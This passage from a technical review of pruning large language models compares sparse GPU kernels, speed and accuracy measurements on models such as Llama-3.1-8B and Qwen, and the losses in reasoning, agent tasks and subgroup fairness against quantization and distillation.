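The top row of the 2:4 example is 0.9, 0, 0.7, 0. The file stores 0.9 and 0.7 and their positions, first and third. For the input (1, 2, 0, 1), the tensor core uses the positions to select the first and third inputs, then computes 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, which takes two multiplications instead of four. Every group of four has exactly two stored weights, so all groups take the same time and no part of the chip has to wait for another. Red Hat (2024) reported a theoretical twofold gain when it added 2:4 kernels to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

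That factor applies to arithmetic, which limits the speed of prompt processing but not of generation for a single user. Generation could still gain from the smaller file, but not with the standard 2:4 kernels. Wang and colleagues, who developed SparseDecoding, tested these kernels with Llama-3.1-8B on an A100. Prompt processing ran at 1.31 to 1.46 times the dense model's speed, but generation ran at 0.85 to 0.87 times.

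This is because the standard 2:4 software is designed to multiply one matrix by another, while generating a token for one user multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers. Kim and colleagues point out that one common tensor-core instruction processes eight columns of input at once, so using it for only one column wastes up to seven eighths of its capacity.

The hardware also requires 50% sparsity, even if removing more than a quarter of a model's weights would reduce its accuracy too much. In the milder 6:8 pattern, two of every eight weights are zero, and chips process such a matrix as if it were dense. *SlideSparse* converts this pattern into one the hardware can speed up. It covers each group of eight weights with three overlapping windows of four (positions 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8) and assigns two of the six remaining weights to each window, so every window fits the 2:4 pattern. The three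 windows take six multiplications instead of eight, so the arithmetic can speed up by a factor of at most 1.33.

### Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B

In February 2026, von Rad and colleagues measured the speed and size of several compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B as part of UniComp. These included versions quantized with AWQ and SmoothQuant, and two Minitron models, which Nvidia pruned and distilled to about half the original's weights.

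| Version | Tokens per second | Response time | GPU memory | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 41,498 | 955 ms | 20.4 GB | 15.0 GB |
| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 42,337 | 938 ms | 20.4 GB | 15.0 GB |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 71,194 | 588 ms | 20.4 GB | 15.0 GB |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 38,150 | 661 ms | 10.5 GB | 5.4 GB |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 55,109 | 717 ms | 20.3 GB | 8.5 GB |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 68,595 | 664 ms | 13.7 GB | 8.5 GB |
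| Minitron, fewer layers | 78,606 | 548 ms | 13.7 GB | 8.5 GB |

Unstructured pruning made the model only 2% faster. The 2:4 version processed 1.72 times as many tokens per second as the dense model, making it slightly faster than the narrower Minitron but slower than the shallower one.

These speeds mostly describe prompt processing, because each request had 1,024 input tokens and only 16 output tokens. Reading all the weights separately for each of the 41,498 tokens processed per second would take over 600 TB per second of bandwidth, far more than any GPU has. The GPU must have used each read of the weights for many tokens, which is when 2:4 tensor cores help most. The 2:4 result is therefore consistent with the slow generation that Wang and colleagues measured.

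Testing with long prompts and short answers also puts 4-bit quantization at a disadvantage. AWQ stores 4-bit weights but multiplies with 16-bit numbers, so the kernel has to convert the weights first and saves no arithmetic. AWQ's throughput was 8% lower than the dense model's. Its much smaller weights would help in a test with long answers.

The memory figures for the 2:4 model are probably too high. Von Rad and colleagues measured memory in a separate perplexity run, where the 8-bit model used as much memory as the dense one despite having a 43% smaller file. The figures may reflect how the software loaded the models more than the methods themselves. Without the zeros, the 2:4 file should take up roughly 9 GB instead of 15.

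Both Minitron models do about 45% less arithmetic than the original, but the one with fewer layers is faster than the one with narrower layers. This is probably because layers run one after another, so removing a layer eliminates a whole step, while narrowing it leaves a smaller step that may use the chip less fully.

However, making these models takes much more computing time. Pruning with Wanda took 41 seconds, while Von Rad and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's retraining took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs, or more than 30,000 GPU-hours.

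### Kernels for generating text

Three papers from 2026 describe kernels that speed up generation with pruned weights. The papers use different chips, pruning patterns and baselines, so their main figures are hard to compare.

The SparseDecoding kernel is for a single user and a regular pattern of zeros. It stores a mask showing which weights were kept, and multiplies the compressed matrix directly by one list of inputs. The pattern must keep half the weights in every group of up to 32. Each 32-bit piece of the mask then contains exactly 16 ones, so every row takes the same number of steps and the chip's parallel threads finish together.

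On A100 chips, this kernel raised the generation speed of Llama-3.1-8B from 96 to 136 tokens per second, which cut the time per token from 10.4 to 7.3 milliseconds. The speedup ceiling of 16/9 would have allowed 5.8 milliseconds. Across four models with 8 to 70 billion weights, generation was 1.34 to 1.48 times as fast as with the dense model in the same software.

The kernel ran about equally fast with the 2:4, 4:8, 8:16 and 16:32 patterns, but larger groups give the pruning method more freedom to choose which weights to keep. The dense Qwen3-14B model scored 5.97 out of 10 on a writing test. When pruned with Wang and colleagues' calibration data, it scored 4.18 with the 2:4 pattern, 5.31 with 8:16 and 5.35 with unstructured pruning. A developer using this kernel for generation therefore has little reason to choose the 2:4 pattern.

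Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, take on the harder case, in which the zeros can be anywhere. Their idea is to rearrange the weights so that the 2:4 tensor cores can still do the multiplication. The unstructured example shows how this works:

```
 0.9    0    0.7   0.4     three weights, one too many
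  0   -0.5    0     0      one weight, one free place
-0.8   0.6   0.5    0      three weights, one too many
  0     0     0    0.8     one weight, one free place
```

The format keeps two weights from the first row, stores the third in an empty slot in the second row, and records where it belongs. It does the same with the third and fourth rows. If a random half of the positions in a large matrix hold weights, 18.75% of those weights exceed the limit of two per group of four. In practice, Lu and colleagues moved 17.7% of the weights between rows and kept less than 1% in a separate list.

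While the model runs, the GPU's general-purpose cores move these weights into a second 2:4 matrix, and the tensor cores multiply both matrices by the input. The general-purpose cores prepare one block of weights while the tensor cores work on the previous one. A note usually takes eight bits because it records only distances from the last moved weight. This brings the total to about 10 bits per position, slightly more than a mask requires.

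Lu and colleagues tested the kernel on H100 chips with matrices from the OPT models and 16 or 32 tokens at a time. At 50% sparsity, it was faster than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for dense multiplication, and up to 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer, an earlier sparse kernel that uses a mask. In complete runs of OPT-30B with 16 requests at once, it produced 26% more tokens per second than SpInfer and used 21.4% less GPU memory than the dense model. That memory saving is about half the percentage saved on the weights alone, partly because pruning does not shrink the key-value caches of the 16 requests.

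Kim and colleagues report larger speed-ups over dense multiplication, but their system, SPDP, both prunes weights and treats near-zero values in each layer's input as zero while the model runs. The kernel can then skip reading the column of weights that each zero would multiply. The skipped columns differ from token to token, so all the weights that survived pruning have to stay in memory.

SPDP stores the matrix column by column so that the kernel can find and skip these columns. When pruning removes 30% of the weights and the kernel skips 30% of the columns, the kernel reads an average of 8.7 bits per position. At 50% each, it reads 4.6 bits, which raises the ceiling on the speedup to about 3.5. Kim and colleagues tested combinations in this range on matrices from many language models. On average, the kernel was 1.88 times as fast as cuBLAS on an A10G and 2.11 times as fast on an L4, two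 Nvidia chips with slower memory than the A100 or H100. These speedups exceed 16/9 because they include the gain from skipping columns.

A faster matrix kernel speeds up a whole model by less than it speeds up the matrix multiplications, since attention and other steps still take time. In complete runs of Llama 2 7B, SPDP generated tokens 1.34 times as fast as SpInfer on average. Kim and colleagues also infer that SPDP saves energy, since it moves fewer bytes per token. This is plausible, but they show no measurements of power use.

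### When does 50% sparsity beat a dense model?

Lu and colleagues write that no earlier kernel could outperform dense multiplication at around 50% sparsity. Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On the A10G, SPDP was 1.88 times as fast as cuBLAS and 1.24 times as fast as SpInfer, so SpInfer was roughly 1.5 times as fast as cuBLAS. The L4 figures give about the same ratio.

The difference comes mainly from the speed of the chip's memory. A sparse kernel has to unpack the weights after reading them, ideally while the next weights arrive. Suppose reading a dense matrix takes 10 microseconds, reading its compressed version takes 5.6, and unpacking takes 8. If reading and unpacking overlap perfectly, the sparse kernel takes 8 microseconds and is faster. If the memory were twice as fast, reading the dense matrix would take 5 microseconds, but unpacking would still take 8, so the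 sparse kernel would be slower.

The A100 and H100 have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the A10G and L4 have slower graphics memory (GDDR). Lu and colleagues' broad statement is therefore true only of chips with HBM. Their claim to be the first to beat dense multiplication covers only these chips and only zeros without a pattern. SparseDecoding beats the dense model on the A100, but it requires a fixed number of zeros in each group, which makes unpacking simpler.

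| Kernel | Chip and memory | Position of the zeros | Work tested | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 2:4 kernels | A100, HBM | 2:4 | Prompts | 1.31–1.46 |
| Standard 2:4 kernels | A100, HBM | 2:4 | Generation | 0.85–0.87 |
| SparseDecoding | A100, HBM | 2:4 to 16:32 | Generation, whole model | 1.34–1.48 |
| SpInfer | H100, HBM | Anywhere | Matrices, 16 or 32 tokens | Below 1 |
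| Lu and colleagues' kernel | H100, HBM | Anywhere | Matrices, 16 or 32 tokens | Above 1 |
| SpInfer | A10G and L4, GDDR | Anywhere | Matrices for generation | About 1.5 |
| SPDP | A10G and L4, GDDR | Anywhere, plus skipped columns | Matrices for generation | 1.88 and 2.11 |

When the zeros can fall anywhere in a weight matrix, pruning still does not speed up the processing of long prompts. Lu and colleagues' kernel was slower on them than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for dense multiplication, and Kim and colleagues found no consistent gain with their own prompt kernel. Both groups suggest using sparse kernels in systems that process prompts and generate replies on separate machines. Kim and colleagues propose using ordinary dense multiplication for prompts and compressed weights for generation. Generation stays faster, but the machines that process prompts need the full-size matrices and so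 save no memory.

### Software and chip support

Most developers can make little use of a kernel from a research paper until the software they already use supports it, and support for pruned weights has recently shrunk. In December 2024, Red Hat presented its 2:4 kernels for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, as a new stage in speeding up language models. The vLLM project later documented how to combine the 2:4 pattern with 4-bit or 8-bit weights on three generations of Nvidia chips.

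In March 2026, a contributor to the project proposed removing the code for sparse formats to simplify the software (kylesayrs, 2026, *Refactor compressors, remove sparsity & CompressedLinear*). LLM Compressor, the library that prepares compressed models for vLLM, has since dropped these formats. vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* attributes this to "lack of hardware support and user interest".

The change affects the 2:4 result from UniComp. Von Rad and colleagues got a speed-up only when they compressed models with LLM Compressor, because vLLM's fast kernels could read its format. A developer who wants the same 1.72-fold speed-up now has to use an older version of the library or find another way to store and run the model. The Minitron models are unaffected because they are ordinary dense networks.

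Nvidia still advertises sparsity in its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, the company gives its new Rubin chip a peak of 50 petaflops for running models "with sparsity" in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The figure for training in the same format is 35 petaflops.

The sparsity behind that 50-petaflop figure appears to be in the numbers a model computes while it runs, rather than in its weights. Nvidia says Rubin can compute attention scores in full, then convert them to a compressed 2:4 form as the model runs. ServeTheHome, reporting from the 2026 Hot Chips conference, calls this feature "adaptive sparsity" and says it skips values near zero in the attention and feed-forward parts of a model. Nvidia told the conference that most models need no changes or fine-tuning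 to use it. A model would need changes if the feature depended on pruned weights, so the figure isn't evidence that pruning makes a model faster on Rubin.

Even a real gain in peak arithmetic speed would not help a single user waiting for a reply, because reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Rubin reads 22 TB per second, so with 4-bit weights and the 35-petaflop rate, it has to process about 400 tokens together before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

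## Which abilities does a pruned language model lose first?

The 2:4 version of Llama-3.1-8B that ran 1.72 times as fast as the dense model solved only 4.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, down from 76.8%. These results come from UniComp, by von Rad and colleagues, which compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The comparison covered two pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT), three quantization methods (AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant) and two distillation methods (Minitron and Low-Rank Clone).

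Four of the scores measure ability. The knowledge score covers five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and questions about common sense. The reasoning score covers GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The multilingual and cultural score combines a translated MMLU with BBQ, a test of social bias. The instruction-following score uses the 300 prompts of IFBench. Each score is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the dense model's, averaged over the tests, so 100% means no loss.

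| Model and pruning | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, 50% | 84% | 68% | 40% | 73% |
| Llama, SparseGPT, 50% | 86% | 74% | 48% | 88% |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 61% | 52% | 31% | 44% |
| Llama, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68% | 59% | 30% | 52% |
| Qwen, Wanda, 50% | 90% | 93% | 79% | 84% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, 50% | 93% | 94% | 76% | 69% |
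| Qwen, Wanda, 2:4 | 83% | 63% | 51% | 71% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 85% | 64% | 47% | 73% |

Reasoning has the lowest score in seven of the eight rows. With Wanda at 50%, Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

These percentages are not corrected for guessing, which inflates both the knowledge and the reasoning scores. Counting only accuracy above the guessing level, Llama with Wanda at 50% kept about 72% of its knowledge score instead of 84%. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, the dense model scored 33% and the pruned one 23%, which counts as 70% retained even though it is below the guessing level. On the two mathematics tests, where guessing hardly helps, the pruned model kept 25% of the dense model's score. Pruning therefore does hurt reasoning more than knowledge, but von Rad and colleagues' description of factual knowledge as "largely preserved" is too generous for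 Llama. The common-sense tests raise the knowledge average, and on MMLU, the broadest test of facts, the model kept only 43% of its margin over guessing.

Qwen lost much less. When Wanda removed 50% of its weights, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.7% to 75.8%, and it kept 90% of its margin over guessing on MMLU. Its accuracy fell further on the harder problems in MATH-500, from 75.6% to 42.6%.

The instruction-following results are less certain because the dense Llama passed only 28% of the 300 prompts. Its 73% retention with Wanda has a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 94%. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which pruning improved instruction following.

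Von Rad and colleagues found that pruning did not consistently cause greater losses in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the dense model starts closer to the guessing level in these languages, so a simple ratio of pruned to dense accuracy understates their loss more. With Wanda at 50%, Llama's average on the translated MMLU fell from 60.3% to 45.1% in ten well-resourced languages and from 47.5% to 31.8% in five others. Llama kept 57% of its accuracy above the guessing level in the first group and 30% in the second. Measured this way, the loss was larger in the second group for all eight pruned versions.

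Small models suffer most. These are GSM8K scores for the Qwen-3 family, with Wanda at 50% sparsity and AWQ at 4 bits:

| Weights | Dense | Wanda | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41.3% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 69.0% | 12.1% | 67.8% |
| 4 billion | 84.5% | 57.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 billion | 88.0% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| 14 billion | 89.3% | 79.0% | 87.5% |

The 32-billion-weight model doesn't fit the trend. Its dense version scored only 71.7% and its SparseGPT version 0.8%, which looks more like a fault in the test run than an effect of size.

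### Choosing an answer and producing one

Knowledge seems to survive pruning, possibly because multiple-choice tests show the model the right answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked Qwen3-8B the same questions in two formats before and after Wanda removed half of its weights. In one format, the model wrote the answer. In the other, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to four possible answers. Of the questions the dense model got right in both formats, the pruned model could still choose the answer but no longer write it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

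The pruned model could still produce many of these answers. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all the tokens the model could write next. When the model always wrote its most probable token, pruning cut accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When it instead sampled ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Putting one example question and answer in the prompt cut the gap between the dense and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

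The example may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer the test requires, and strict marking may exaggerate the loss. The dense model gave the date of the Azores' discovery as "Around 1427", and the pruned model gave it as "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, although it is only less precise.

Removing whole layers widens the gap between a model's scores on multiple-choice tests and its scores on tests where it must write the answer itself. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted the feed-forward parts of eight layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, fell only from 62.1% to 59.1%, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.4% to zero. Its score on NQ-Open fell from 27.9% to 2.0%, and long chains of reasoning can't explain that loss because NQ-Open's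 questions need only short factual answers. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* reports that on an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, models pruned in N:M patterns lost over 97% of their accuracy on a set of factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable. How much knowledge a pruned model appears to keep therefore depends heavily on the test's format.

He and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the computation. The model first gives every token *v* a raw score *z*ᵥ, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

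$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 9, and pruning changes them to 9 and 10. The two lists of scores still point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. But the probabilities change from 73% and 27% to 27% and 73%, a cosine similarity of only 0.65, and the other token is now more likely. A multiple-choice test compares a few fixed options once, but when a model writes an answer, it chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, and a wrong choice becomes part of the input for all later ones.

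### Long answers and failures to stop

Mathematics could also suffer more than short factual questions because small errors accumulate over many steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of solutions without a mistake. At 95% per step, it completes 36%. The pattern in UniComp fits this explanation, but the final scores don't show how often individual steps went wrong.

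The damage is also hard to repair by retraining. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* retrained layer-pruned models on self-generated answers to GSM8K problems, but the models still performed well below the unpruned model.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have a more specific problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several of them and looked at how they failed on problems that the dense versions had solved. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, pruned with SparseGPT, on the harder problems of MATH-500:

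| Sparsity | Correct | Did not finish within 16,384 tokens | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

Nearly all the additional errors at 60% sparsity came from answers that never finished. In 41% of those, the model had already written the correct answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in, but kept checking and repeating itself. On a harder competition test, AIME-25, Nguyen and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 tokens. At 50% sparsity, the share of unfinished answers fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy stayed almost the same.

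Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models the dense model's finished reasoning to test whether they could still detect when to stop. At the correct stopping point, the 7-billion-weight model gave the token that ends the reasoning a probability above 92% at 50% and 60% sparsity, but about 4% at 70%. Up to 60% sparsity, then, the model can detect a good stopping point but often fails to reach one by itself. They reduced the looping without retraining by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values as it wrote, and accuracy improved.

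They conclude that much of the loss occurs because the model fails to stop, rather than because it fails to reason. That may be an overstatement, since a model that writes the correct answer somewhere in a long chain of thought wouldn't necessarily have chosen it. At 50% sparsity, wrong answers were also slightly more common than unfinished ones.

Looping can cancel the savings from pruning. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that some pruned reasoning models took longer than the unpruned ones because they wrote more tokens, and gave worse answers.

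Repeated attempts can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) gave models up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each programming problem. With half its experts removed, GLM-4.7-Flash kept 76% of its single-attempt accuracy, but the number of problems it solved at least once matched the full model's. Halving the width of the feed-forward parts instead cut that number to 19% of the original, though the resulting model was about the same size as the one with fewer experts. Halving the width also reduced the number of weights active for each token, which removing experts hardly does.

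Allowing 2,048 attempts makes the test lenient. Answers in AIME, one of the mathematics sets, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. Programs are much harder to guess. Heavy pruning also greatly increases the number of attempts a model needs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 20 attempts per AIME problem to reach 90% of its full coverage. With half its experts removed it needed 22, and with 80% removed it needed 1,319, which took 60 times as many tokens as the full model.

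### Calibration data unlike the task

The web pages normally used as calibration data contain few worked solutions. To test whether this harms reasoning, von Rad and colleagues replaced the web text with equal numbers of training problems from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They then pruned both models to 50% with SparseGPT.

| Test | Llama, dense | Llama, web text | Llama, problems | Qwen, dense | Qwen, web text | Qwen, problems |
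|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 36.9% | 55.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 75.6% | 43.2% | 59.0% |
| MMLU | 61.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 71.7% | 70.9% | 80.4% | 75.4% | 71.1% |

The new data recovered 45% of Llama's loss on GSM8K but only 17% of its loss on MATH-500, so unsuitable calibration text caused a good part of the GSM8K loss. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from calibrating on problems written in the same style as the test, although the calibration data did not include the test questions.

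Von Rad and colleagues suggest that web text may explain why pruning spares knowledge and harms reasoning, but their Llama results fit this poorly. If web text protected knowledge at the expense of reasoning, replacing it should have lowered the MMLU score, but the score rose by almost nine points. Web text seems to have been a poor choice for both knowledge and reasoning. The test on which both models lost accuracy was HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can identify the likely continuation of a text.

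Other researchers also found that matching the calibration data to the task helps. Wang and colleagues saw this on GSM8K when they removed attention heads and neurons. Lucas and colleagues considerably improved SparseGPT's results on reasoning models by calibrating on the model's own chains of thought.

But calibrating on a narrow sample can leave other abilities less protected. When *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* pruned Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT and calibrated only on GSM8K math problems, the model kept 66% of its mathematics score and 40% of its programming score. With a broader, mostly mathematical mixture, it kept 63% and 49%. The choice of calibration data matters more for SparseGPT than for Wanda, because SparseGPT also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights.

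### Pruning, quantization and distillation at similar sizes

Comparing 50% sparsity with 4-bit quantization favours pruning, because a 16-bit model with half its weights removed takes an average of 9 bits per original weight, including the mask. Pruning would have to remove 81% of the weights to reach 4 bits, far more than one-shot methods can remove without ruining the model. It is fairer to compare 50% sparsity with 8-bit quantization.

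The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B in UniComp. The sizes of the pruned models assume a file that leaves out the zeros, but the files in the test included them.

| Version | Size | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, 50% anywhere | about 9 GB | 86% | 74% | 48% | 88% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | about 9 GB | 68% | 59% | 30% | 52% |
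| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 8.5 GB | 97% | 82% | 88% | 96% |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 8.5 GB | 95% | 65% | 61% | 45% |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 8.5 GB | 92% | 66% | 47% | 49% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.4 GB | 100% | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5.4 GB | 100% | 96% | 87% | 100% |

Both 4-bit models beat both pruned ones on every score despite being much smaller. Quantization still lowered the MATH-500 score, from 30.2% to 22.0% with AWQ and to 19.8% with GPTQ.

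Distillation gave mixed results. The narrower Minitron model, retrained on almost 200 billion tokens, kept more knowledge and reasoning than the pruned models but followed instructions worse than either. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the distilled model, Low-Rank Clone, has 43% fewer weights than the original. It scored 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 42.6% for the model pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity.

An older comparison helps explain why quantization does so well. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) compares 50% sparsity with 8-bit weights and 75% sparsity with 4-bit weights, which take equal space if the pruning mask is ignored. For normally distributed weights, it calculates that rounding to 4 bits gives a squared error of about 1.2% of the weights' mean square, while setting the smallest 75% to zero gives about 28%. Rounding moves each weight a short distance, whereas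 pruning at this level moves most of them to zero. Very large weights make rounding less accurate because the available values must cover a wider range, but pruning did better only at around 2 or 3 bits.

Retraining did not change the result much. Kuzmin and colleagues retrained nine networks equally after pruning and after quantization, and quantization nearly always did better. At the 4-bit level, the language model OPT-350M had a perplexity of 15.3 after quantization and 35.4 after pruning, compared with 14.8 for the original. These figures overstate pruning's disadvantage for today's language models, because they come from removing weights by magnitude alone and from only one small language model. UniComp used better pruning methods and larger models, and quantization still did better.

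### When compression methods are combined

A developer who needs a very small model may want to prune and quantize it. Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, tested whether the losses simply add up, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. For each test, he calculated

$$I=\text{both}-\text{pruned}-\text{quantized}+\text{dense}$$

where each term is a model's score. Suppose the dense model scores 40%, and either method alone lowers this to 35%. If the losses add up, the model with both scores 30% and *I* is zero. If it scores 12%, *I* is −18.

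On Falcon3-1B, GSM8K and MMLU fell by 16 to 20 points more than expected from the separate losses. In several combinations, GSM8K accuracy reached zero. The extra loss was greatest when pruning removed 20% to 30% of the weights and had mostly disappeared at 50%.

A positive *I* doesn't make heavy pruning safer. If pruning alone lowers a score from 40% to 2%, quantization can lower it by at most 2 more points. If the model scores 35% with quantization alone and zero with both methods, *I* is +3, even though the combined model solves no problems.

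Scores on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, rose by 7 to 14 points more than expected. Bouriel suggests that moderate combined compression might help where factual reliability matters. But scores could also rise because compression removed the misconceptions along with the model's other knowledge. This explanation is more likely, since MMLU scores collapsed at the same time.

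The evidence is mixed on whether to prune or quantize first. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) found that the stronger compression should come second for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. In Bouriel's smaller models, the order changed scores by only a point or two.

Combining different kinds of pruning does not always help either. Song and Zheng removed experts, feed-forward neurons and layers from the same model. The pruned model solved fewer problems than one of similar total size that had lost only experts, although it also used fewer weights per token.

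### Tasks for agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, for example by calling other programs and reading their output. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave such tasks to 15 models, including versions pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT and versions quantized with GPTQ and AWQ. Their benchmark, ACBench, covers tool use, workflow planning, finding information in long texts, and complete tasks in simulated environments.

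Planning declined least, with most methods lowering workflow scores by less than 5%. Magnitude pruning was the main exception. Quantization generally preserved tool use better than pruning did, although unstructured Wanda came close. Tool-use performance fell more when models had to write their calls in JSON, a strict data format, than when they could use plain text, probably because a small error such as a misplaced bracket can make a JSON call unusable.

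Compressed models did much worse on complete tasks. Even 4-bit quantization, which lowered performance by only 1% to 3% on workflows and tool use, lowered accuracy on complete tasks by 10% to 15%. Among the compressed models with about 7 billion weights, only those compressed with AWQ or Wanda still performed acceptably. These rankings are uncertain because each set of tasks had only 20 to 90 environments. However, the larger loss on complete tasks is consistent with the results for Kimi-K2, which became much worse at using tools over several turns after REAP removed half its experts.

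## Do the extra errors fall on particular groups?

Hooker and colleagues found that pruning affected some ImageNet classes more than others, then looked for the individual images it affected. Any two networks trained from different random weights disagree on some images, so comparing one dense network with one pruned network would prove little. They therefore trained 30 dense networks and 30 at each level of sparsity, and took each set's most common answer for each image. They counted an image as affected if the dense and pruned sets had different most common answers, whether or not either was right.

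The dense networks were right on 76.68% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% sparse | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparse | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparse | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparse | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights, no pruning | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic, no pruning | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

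Rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits should change hardly any answers, so the 2,019 images in that row probably reflect chance differences between sets of networks. Compared with that baseline, 50% sparsity affected few extra images, while 90% sparsity affected about 3,000 extra.

To find out what the affected images had in common, 85 volunteers described 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required telling closely related classes apart, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). Blur and similar faults were equally common in both groups. Dense networks also did poorly on these images, correctly classifying only 40% of those affected at 90% sparsity. Many of the images have no single right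 answer, so pruning can change an answer without making it worse.

### Hair colour and subgroups

Changed answers are more serious if they fall mainly on one group of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA labels each person as male or not male and as young or not young. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. The table shows error rates before and after pruning to 95% sparsity.

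| Group | All errors | Others wrongly called blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.0% → 29.6% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Young people | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Older people | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.5% → 33.1% |
| Older men | 2.50% → 3.73% | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.9% → 71.5% |

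Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning consistently harms under-represented groups more, but their evidence is stronger for age than for sex. They point out that the rate of wrong "blond" answers rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women. Those are relative changes from small starting values, and in percentage points the increases were 0.46 and 0.27. The share of blond people missed rose more for women (7.7 points) than for men (5.3 points), and the total error rate rose by about a quarter of its original value for both sexes. These figures therefore don't show that pruning harmed men more. For age, pruning harmed older people more than young people in all three columns.

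### Why a small group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation based on the Taylor expansion that Le Cun and colleagues used to score weights. They apply it to each group separately. If pruning changes the weights by δ, the rise in group *a*'s loss satisfies

$$R(a)\;\le\;\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert+\tfrac12\,\lambda_a\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\text{higher-order terms}$$

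where *g*ₐ lists the slopes of the loss on that group's data and λₐ is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction.

At the end of training, the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights are zero for the training set as a whole, but not for each group. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the data and another 10%, with slopes *g*₁ and *g*₂. The overall slope is zero if 0.9*g*₁ + 0.1*g*₂ = 0, so *g*₂ = −9*g*₁. A small change in the weights then changes the small group's loss nine times as much as the large group's, in the opposite direction.

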